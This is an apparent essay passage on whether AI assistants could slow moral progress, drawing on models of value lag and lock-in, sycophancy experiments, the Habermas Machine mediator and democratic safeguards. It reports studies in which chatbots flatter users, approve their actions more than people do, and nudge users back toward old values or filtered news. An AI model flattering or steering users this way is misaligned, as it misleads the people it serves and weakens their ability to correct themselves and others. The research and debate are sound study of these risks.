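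One objection is that friction protects people from bad norms, as an immune system protects them from infection. Westra and Kelly accept that it sometimes does, but say its function is instead to keep people behaving like their neighbours, whatever the neighbours do. Friction also seems likely to be strongest when a new rule demands something of the person hearing it. Eugenics demanded almost nothing of the comfortable people who supported it, so it may have caused them little friction.

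Westra and Kelly also distinguish the irritation of affective friction from anger at oppression. The philosopher Céline Leboeuf describes the alienation that black people and others can feel from constantly having to see themselves through the eyes of a racist society, and she argues that the resulting anger can move them to act. That anger comes from rules that have stayed the same, while affective friction comes from rules that are changing. The two can feel alike, and people who are merely out of step with new rules may believe they are victims. A system that measured only how upset people were could not tell the two feelings apart, and might soothe both.

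Soothing the listener could sometimes help a new idea gain acceptance. Westra and Kelly suggest appealing to people's curiosity and praising those who follow a new norm instead of shaming those who don't, though they are unsure how to put this into practice. If an AI could make the man with the sandwich curious, he might listen to the vegan for the first time. But a system that aimed only at satisfaction would have no particular reason to do this, because it would be simpler to let him enjoy his lunch and seat the vegan with people who already agreed with her.

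## Models and experiments on AI and changing values

To satisfy people's present wants, an AI system needs some record of those wants. People change their minds, so the record is always at least slightly out of date. If the system also influences what people want, it may pull them back towards values they were about to abandon.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a mathematical model of this problem. It models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values. The paper builds on the view in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems, so a system can't just find out what they already want.

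### An assistant that remembers

The model represents a person's values as a point, V, in a space with many dimensions. The assistant's record of those values, M, is a running average of V's past positions. A third point, E, represents the values that would serve the person best in current circumstances. At every step, the assistant pulls V towards M with strength α, for example by continuing to suggest bacon recipes to someone who has begun to have doubts about meat. Experience pulls V towards E at rate w, and M moves towards V at rate λ.

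Suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed, v. In the long run V and M move at that speed too, each some distance behind. M moves at λ times its distance from V, so it can only keep up by trailing V by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls V backwards with a force of αv/λ. Experience has to cancel that pull and also move V forwards at speed v, so w × lag = v + αv/λ. This gives:

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

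The table uses the model's default settings of w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The last column divides the lag by v to show how many steps a person's values are behind.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 40 |

People lag a little even without an assistant, because learning takes time. A strong pull makes the lag five times as long, but faster updating removes most of the difference. The model's steps don't correspond to a fixed number of days or years, so it can't be used to predict how long a real society would take to change its views.

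The user may not notice the lag. With λ = 0.1, the assistant's record is only 0.02 behind the user's own values, however far both are behind circumstances. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record doesn't match their values, but with a gap this small they would still use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also simulated sudden changes in E. In one set of simulations, they moved it by 0.8, on scales that run from −1 to 1, and counted the steps until people's values served them 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when α was higher, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a smaller simulation of 150 steps, they moved E by 1.5 at step 30. With α at 0.1, people's values fit E very poorly at first but recovered quickly, whereas with α at 0.5 the fit stayed poor and people kept using their assistants heavily.

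Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but this may partly reflect when the simulation stopped. They prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in their basic model. With the default settings, their equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain at step 150 when α is 0.5, and about 6% when α is 0.1. The larger gap would then halve about every 90 steps. So the basic model predicts slow change more than permanent lock-in, although people might never catch up if circumstances kept changing.

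### Flattery, filtered news and slow institutions

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In the DeepMind model, it hides the mismatch between the assistant's record and the user's current values. Suppose the record is 0.5 away from what a person now values. With the default settings, that person's use of an honest assistant would be about 29%, but if flattery hid 80% of the mismatch's effect, use would be about 78%.

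Tomašev and colleagues conclude that sycophancy makes the trust trap harder to escape. But in the version of their model that they solve, the assistant's influence on a person's values doesn't depend on how much the person uses it. Flattery therefore leads people to delegate more tasks to an out-of-date assistant but doesn't further slow the change in their values. It would if influence grew with use, which seems likely and which their more general equation allows.

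In another extension of the model, the assistant filters what people learn about the world. If half of what they learned reflected the assistant's record instead of current circumstances, the lag at α = 0.4 would rise from 0.20 to 0.42. This extension is probably the part of the model closest to the history of protest. The photographs from Birmingham in 1963 could only affect people who saw them, and an assistant that chose news to suit its users' past tastes might not have shown those photographs.

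Slow change in people can also slow institutions. In a further version of the model, E itself moves towards the population's average values, as laws might follow public opinion. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people respond to circumstances, then without AI influence society would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With α at 0.4 and λ at 0.1, it would change at a sixth of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

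### Keeping up and getting better

E measures how well values fit circumstances, which can differ greatly from how good they are. A Birmingham store owner who acted on a belief in integration in 1962 risked losing his business licence, so in the model his values would count as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values might protect people when, for example, a society starts to abandon human rights. Assistants that kept Americans attached to the values of 1890 might have slowed the spread of eugenics.

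The model also has no organised dissenters. People's values change at random by small amounts, and each person moves towards the average of their neighbours' values. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same circumstances, this social influence has no effect on the population's average values, because two neighbours influence each other equally. The committed minorities in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, however, could win because they refused to change. The Quakers who petitioned Parliament in 1783 were trying to change what British society rewarded, and nobody in the basic model can do that. The model therefore describes how quickly people respond to a change that has already happened. It can't directly test whether there would be less contention, or whether less contention would mean less progress.

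The DeepMind model also keeps the same people throughout, so no younger generation replaces an older one, and it gives everyone an assistant with the same settings. Nobody has measured α in real life. There is good evidence that AI systems can influence people, though not necessarily towards their own past views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. An assistant that had this effect would loosen old beliefs, which the model's assistants can't do.

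### Telling a change of mind from noise

Using faster updating to solve the lag assumes that when people's answers change, their values have changed too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

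Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled. The results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

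Some of this was probably noise from tiredness or inattention, but not all of it looked random. Some participants relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Their choices alone don't show whether they had worked out what they thought or were saving effort. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. For a model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was about 5 points. Predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

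This makes λ hard to set. An assistant that updates quickly will treat a tired answer as a new conviction, but one that updates slowly will dismiss real changes of mind as tiredness. Moral change often begins with a few people giving an unusual answer, so a system that smoothed out unusual answers might remove the evidence of that change. The study covers only two weeks of hypothetical choices by people who weren't doctors, and nobody was trying to change their minds. It therefore provides little evidence about slower moral changes, such as the shift in British opinion on slavery, which took decades.

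### When people and AI learn from each other

In the basic DeepMind model, each assistant learns only from its own user. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a single AI system that learns from everyone and then advises everyone. A user tells the system what she thinks, and the system includes her opinion in its summary of what people believe. When she reads the summary, she takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The system then learns from her new confidence, so it counts her original opinion again.

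Qiu and colleagues show mathematically when this double counting leads users to a false belief. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by how much the system trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the system. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if the product is below 1, but becomes certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. Trust of 1 would mean trusting the other's view as much as one's own. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. When the researchers set the product at 1.1, all 15 simulations converged on a false belief, even though everyone continued to receive accurate new evidence.

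A chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily mislead them all. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give a source less trust per member when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against the loop. Their formal model concerns a quantity with a correct value. Moral questions may not have one, but double counting could still make a majority opinion look better supported than it is. Had it occurred in Massachusetts in 1895, it might have made women's indifference to the vote seem to confirm itself.

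They also simulated the loop with language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with different opinions, and also an authority whose only knowledge was a summary of those opinions. After 200 rounds of consulting the authority on questions such as whether population decline is good for young people, the simulated people had mostly converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, which partly determined the result. Real people, unlike the simulated ones, also talk to one another and notice what happens around them.

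Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a free website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study, as expected if newer models were feeding people's recent opinions back to them.

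A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users estimated that updates reduced variety on all six measures. Only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure fell just short. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary. What people type is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for tax questions will mention fewer moral ideas without having abandoned any.

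### What flattery does in an argument

Experiments on flattering chatbots give more direct evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who gets flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single interaction with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

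An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives details of two of the experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in both experiments then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to put things right, for example by apologising.

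| Effect of the flattering AI | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.03 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | 1.34 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect was smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about them. The flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless rated these responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more flattering.

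The experiment compared a flattering AI with one that withheld approval, so it doesn't show whether people who talked to the flattering AI behaved worse than they would have with no AI. Participants also reported their intentions immediately after one conversation, and some may have apologised a week later anyway.

Results also conflict on whether flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with a measurably flattering AI system brought the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions closer together. By contrast, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate sycophantic AI, cites a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues called "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence". One possible explanation is that even a flattering chatbot gives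 people information they hadn't considered, and the effect of that information may depend on the subject and on how firmly they already held their views.

The finding about repair is relevant to moral progress because many moral complaints begin as a dispute between two people. A husband whose wife says he treats her unfairly could ask a chatbot and be told that his behaviour is understandable. This would protect him from the kind of correction Anderson thinks powerful people need. But his wife could ask too, and a chatbot that agreed with her might make her surer of a complaint she had been taught to suppress. Flattery could therefore produce more people with grievances and fewer willing to listen to them. It is unclear whether that would lead to more protest or less, and it might depend on whether the people with grievances found one another.

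### Willingness to protest

Some experiments have begun to measure whether AI affects political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) includes a comparison of eight methods of persuasion used by chatbots. One method aimed to arouse moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice, and another got people to plan when, where and how they would act. Campaigners have long used both methods, so AI could stir up discontent as well as soothe it. But these chatbots had been told to persuade people to act, and a system built to keep people satisfied would be unlikely to provoke outrage.

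Persuasion was less successful in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), an experiment that tested whether chatbots could make people more willing to help immigrants by describing the relationship between immigrants and other residents in different ways. Most of the planned tests found no significant effect on people's willingness to give or act, or on whether they signed up for emails. Only the chatbot that presented everyone as members of one group made people more willing to act. The experiment concerns wants about others, but signing up for an email demands much less than the sugar boycott did.

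The argument about AI most needs evidence on whether months of ordinary AI use make people more or less willing to protest or organise, and none of these studies tests this. An experiment could recruit people who share a grievance, such as the tenants of a negligent landlord, and give a random half an AI assistant for a year. It could then count how many in each half joined a tenants' union or withheld their rent. It would also need to separate the effects of flattery from those of real help. Even if her assistant never flattered her, a tenant might skip the union meeting because it got her boiler repaired, while her neighbours' boilers are still broken.

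## Ways moral change might continue

The pessimistic argument that moral improvement would slow or stop holds only if nothing can replace contention. Contention was often a terrible way to learn. The war in Saint-Domingue probably killed more than 100,000 people, and about 40,000 black Union soldiers died in the American Civil War. Few people would prefer conflict if AI could bring about the same improvements peacefully.

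### Learning without a fight

Anderson thinks contention disrupts the routines of the powerful and also informs them, and AI could gather much of that information without the disruption. Clarkson had to travel from port to port to question sailors, but an AI could interview every sailor and every captive in their own languages. It could have told General Banks what freed people needed before he gave his order. It could also have pointed out to Condorcet that he wanted equality immediately for women but only after decades for slaves.

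AI might also help represent people who are absent. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model could offer a "view from everywhere", because it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people without being any of them. He presents this as a hypothesis and warns that a model also inherits the gaps in its training text. For slavery, those gaps would have been enormous, because slaveholders wrote volumes in their own defence while most slaves never had the chance to learn to write. To represent slaves, a model trained on American books of 1850 would have had to give a few narratives like Douglass's far more weight than their share of the text.

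But a lack of information was only part of the problem. If Brown is right, many Britons already felt uneasy about the slave trade and did nothing. AI-aided reflection might have helped more with eugenics, because its supporters relied on false claims about heredity that a well-informed adviser could have corrected. But the adviser would have needed better science than many textbooks of the time contained.

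In their Forethought essay on moral convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to correct factual mistakes, and also reasoning errors that people recognise once someone points them out. They imagine each person running billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection. AI might also find moral arguments that no human would have thought of.

They doubt that all this would lead people to agree. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. Similarly, people who start with slightly different values could reflect for a long time without making any mistakes and end up with very different views.

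People might also ignore the results. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and people could restrict their AI advisers in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after endless reflection he would see no reason to put his partner before a stranger, but he will probably still buy the present. Jamaica's planters are unlikely to have asked an adviser whether they should own slaves, or to have obeyed if it had said no.

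However, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach a future nearly as good as possible, and even small disagreements could leave us far short of that. Ending the slave trade required much less agreement. Quakers, evangelicals and cotton manufacturers disagreed about much else but supported the same Act. AI-aided reflection could therefore fail to unite people's values and still produce a lot of moral progress.

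MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss how comfort might help. People tend to run out of things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others, so they may spend a larger share on others as they get richer. On this view, an AI that satisfied people's wants for themselves would free them to act on their wants about others. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants, such as a wish to own more and more galaxies, may also never be satisfied.

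People who care strongly about a wrong could also pay those who care less to stop committing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade. Britain did something similar in 1833, when Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders. The payment helped end slavery without a war, but the enslaved people received none of it, because trade gives most to those who have something to sell. The payment also followed decades of petitions and a major revolt, so it didn't replace contention.

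### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator they had built for people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. People ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to draft a revised version. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

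In one experiment, a member of each group also tried to write a statement that the others would accept. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These members had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professional mediators.

The process also changed people's opinions. Agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side (a group split 80 to 20 scores 60). In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when their statements won, so mediation itself may matter more than the use of AI.

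The results for dissenting minorities are mixed. When a group was divided, the smaller side made up 29% of it on average. The first statements gave that side's views a weight of 0.29, in proportion to its size, and the revised ones gave them more than their share, at 0.36. But the minority gained members in only 20–26% of these discussions, compared with 29–32% for the majority, even though a majority has more members who could change sides.

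The machine also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which suggests that mediation can change what people want for others. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Participants gave their views immediately before and after the discussions, and nobody had to give up anything as a result.

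Stopping at common ground has sometimes been a mistake. In 1792 the House of Commons compromised by voting to end the slave trade gradually, and the trade continued for another fifteen years. A mediator could have written an excellent statement of that compromise, but the enslaved people on the ships would have had no part in writing it.

Private mediation also keeps dissenters apart. This protects timid people from pressure, but it removes the kind of contact Manchester's petitioners had when they signed with their brothers and talked at inns. Someone who tells only the mediator about a grievance may never find an ally. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this kind of mediation does little to build trust and empathy.

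They also consider how to include many more people. For example, 1,000 residents could start at 100 tables of ten, and the machine could combine the tables' statements into ten, then combine those into one. Making the tables larger instead might produce short, bland statements that everyone can accept because they say little. Combining statements in stages would make the process easier to check, but any bias could build up from round to round. If each of the three rounds lost a fifth of a minority's influence, about 51% would be left (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

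Ordinary language models seem to have such a bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and tested how well 18 models summarised them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine may do better because its simulated election gives everyone a vote. Its designers note that a different voting rule could give dissenters more influence, but somebody would have to choose that rule.

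AI can also show people what others already think. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes discovering a consensus in this way from having AI write one. It cites research in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties and made people more willing to act together. If unease about the slave trade was as common as Brown thinks, a chart like this in 1780 might have led people to speak out sooner, by helping them organise rather than by making their disagreement go away.

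### Whether democracy needs friction

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in Noema magazine, HennyGe Wichers objects that the Habermas Machine's designers decided in advance that agreement was the goal. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality can conflict in ways that no discussion will resolve. In her view, democracy deals with such conflicts by letting the losers keep speaking against the decision and try to reverse it later. She argues that people who lose under an algorithm's decision have no such standing.

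The history of women's suffrage supports her view. Men in Colorado rejected votes for women and then accepted them sixteen years later, and Swiss men did the same twelve years apart. Campaigners could try again because a defeat wasn't permanent.

Wichers also criticises how the researchers chose the questions. They used a language model to generate questions and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Removing such questions was reasonable in an experiment but would be dangerous in a legislature. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them, partly because Southern members found them offensive.

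Wichers's broader claim, that a system designed to find consensus will always give dissent too little weight, is too strong. The machine's revised statements gave minorities more than their share of weight. Tessler and colleagues also point out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Wichers's objection is a stronger argument against making such a system's output binding than against using it to inform people who will go on arguing.

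Wichers prefers tools that feed into political conflict, such as the chatbot that a new Japanese party, Team Mirai, used in the 2026 election. It answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions, which helped the party notice voters who doubted the tax cuts other parties promised. The party chose to represent these voters and won 11 seats. But the chatbot limited the conversation too, since its published code contained a list of blocked words.

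"Friction" can mean slow procedures or contact with people who object to a rule. Gao (2026), in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls it "a pillar of democracy" and says that it demands deliberation and restrains radical government, which mostly describes slow procedures. These hindered campaigners for women's suffrage, who needed a majority of male voters to amend each state's constitution. The second kind of friction helped the campaigners, because others had to deal with people who objected to the existing rule and would not go away. A society could make its rules easier to change and still expose people to those who object to them.

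### Keeping a way back

People could also limit what an AI system may settle permanently. Its decisions could expire unless people renewed them, as a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. Some person or group could have the power to veto changes, and a limit on the speed of change would give others time to notice a mistake. The most cautious approach would be to forbid the system to do anything people could not later undo.

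These safeguards would have helped in some of the historical cases. Virginia's sterilisation law lasted fifty years, and a sunset clause would have forced legislators to vote on it again. They might have renewed it in the 1930s, but would have found that harder to justify in the 1950s. But repeal could not undo an operation, so the sterilisations needed a stronger safeguard than a sunset clause.

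Vetoes are riskier because they protect whatever rule already exists. The House of Lords used its power to delay abolition in 1792. If slaves had held a veto over the laws that governed them, slavery could hardly have survived, but nobody gave them one. A designer who adds a veto therefore has to decide who holds it, and the people with the strongest claim to it may have the least influence over the design.

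Another option is to let communities live by different rules. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) argues that AI developers should think less about uniting people's morals and more about managing their conflicts. It questions what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would agree on a single ethics. Communities with different rules could try Anderson's experiments in living, and people elsewhere could learn from the results, though perhaps slowly. Women in New Zealand voted in 1893, but the men of Massachusetts still voted against women's suffrage in 1915.

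Some patches of the quilt could also be terrible. The United States before the Civil War was a quilt of slave states and free states. Its politicians tried to manage the conflict by keeping the two sides balanced, and in 1820 they agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. This helped keep the peace between the states, but it left people in Missouri enslaved. Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that a quilt can be stitched well or badly whatever its patterns, and that people can rigorously study which methods of living together work. But good relations between communities don't protect people trapped inside a terrible one.

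A right to leave would protect many of those people. Slavery depended on catching people who ran away, so it could not have lasted long if anyone had been free to walk to another state. Outsiders would also learn something about life in the community when people left. The right would do little for children, animals or people who had learned not to want anything else.

Other proposals concern what AI systems should aim at. *Position*, a 2026 workshop paper by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, argues against aligning AI to people's combined preferences, because people say they want honest advice but reward systems that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. They think this fits what people aspire to better than what people reward in the moment.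 *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a system should keep real conflicts of values visible, and users should be able to tell whether it has changed its answer for a reason or just to please them.

An AI like this would be less likely to tell the husband who treats his wife unfairly that his behaviour is understandable. The requirement of lawfulness is harder to reconcile with the history of moral progress. The Bostonians who rescued Shadrach broke the law, and King was arrested for marching in defiance of a court order. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and reply that most lawbreaking is selfish. That is probably true, but some of the people who did most to change the law broke it for unselfish reasons.

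### Who would use these protections

If nobody felt aggrieved, people might leave their right to protest unused and renew every expiring law without reading it. When Massachusetts asked women about suffrage in 1895, only about 4% of those eligible answered. This problem would be less severe if some people still wanted things for others, because they would keep objecting on others' behalf. But they might be few, and most people might prefer not to listen.

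Some protections don't depend on anyone complaining. Elections happen on a fixed date, and a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery can examine a rule that nobody has questioned. People may also use a power they never asked for. In New Zealand, most women had not petitioned for the vote, yet 78% registered for the first election in which they could use it.

They would still need practice to use it well. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes collecting citizens' opinions from forming citizens, and says that "the output of democratic participation is the participant herself". Mill thought much the same about jury service. The civil rights volunteers who went to Mississippi also tended to belong to several organisations already.

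This is a problem for proposals to let AI take part in politics on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives because even a very fast mediator has to wait for busy people to read and write. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to give each citizen a digital "twin", and notes that ordinary deliberation favours people with more power, status and information. A twin could speak up for a citizen who works nights or fears public speaking. But the citizen would get no practice at arguing, and if her wants had shrunk to fit her circumstances, the twin would repeat those shrunken wants.

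AI could also raise objections itself. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this in groups where junior members had less power. When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and less marginalised. But interventions that the group ignores can make things worse for the minority, according to the study. People could go on talking to an AI critic indefinitely, as segregationists did with their opponents, unless its objections had some consequence. For example, an objection could delay a decision until a randomly chosen group of citizens had considered it.

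### Keeping people aggrieved

Even if discontent has driven moral progress, it would be wrong to keep people miserable so that they go on protesting. Doing so would break Kant's rule that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Kant did think that nature used conflict to develop human talents, but unlike nature, a designer who could feed hungry people and left them hungry for the sake of progress would be choosing to do so.

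Some reformers do face a choice like this. A campaigner who opposes larger cages because they might soothe the public's conscience accepts worse conditions for hens now in the hope of freeing all hens sooner. Someone who judges only by results could defend this if the hope were well founded. But the evidence for that hope is poor, since campaigners against battery cages went on to oppose enriched cages too. Misery doesn't reliably produce protest either. Most of Marienthal's unemployed became resigned, and Douglass wanted freedom more whenever his life improved.

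Birmingham's protesters also used suffering to persuade people, but they marched against a wrong done to them, and nobody had kept segregation going to give them a reason to march. The decision to send children can still be criticized, because a child may not understand the danger.

The moral objection doesn't apply to telling people truths that make them discontented. Douglass wrote that he sometimes felt learning to read had been a curse, because it showed him how wretched his condition was without giving him a way out. Teaching him did not wrong him, because slavery was already harming him and he had an interest in understanding it. A system that hid the truth to keep him content would have put his contentment ahead of that interest.

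The objection also doesn't apply to preserving people's freedom and power to act on a grievance if they ever have one. A person can have plenty to eat as well as a vote, property that nobody can take away and the right to meet her neighbours without permission. Ugandans who received grants became better off and more willing to support the opposition. Slaveholders, by contrast, gave the people they enslaved whisky at Christmas but no power to act on their grievances.

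Preserving some kinds of power would hurt the people who hold it. Miners can bargain by striking because people need coal, but once machines could mine it, it would be cruel to keep miners underground just to preserve that power. The right to vote and a share in owning the machines would be better sources of power, if people could make them secure.

Safeguards against hasty change can also do harm. If a new medicine had to wait for a public vote, some patients would die during the delay, and their deaths would matter even though nobody was using them to achieve anything. It therefore makes sense for the safeguards to depend on what the system is doing. It could treat a sick person as soon as she agreed, but it should wait much longer, and ask many more people, before changing what a whole population wants.
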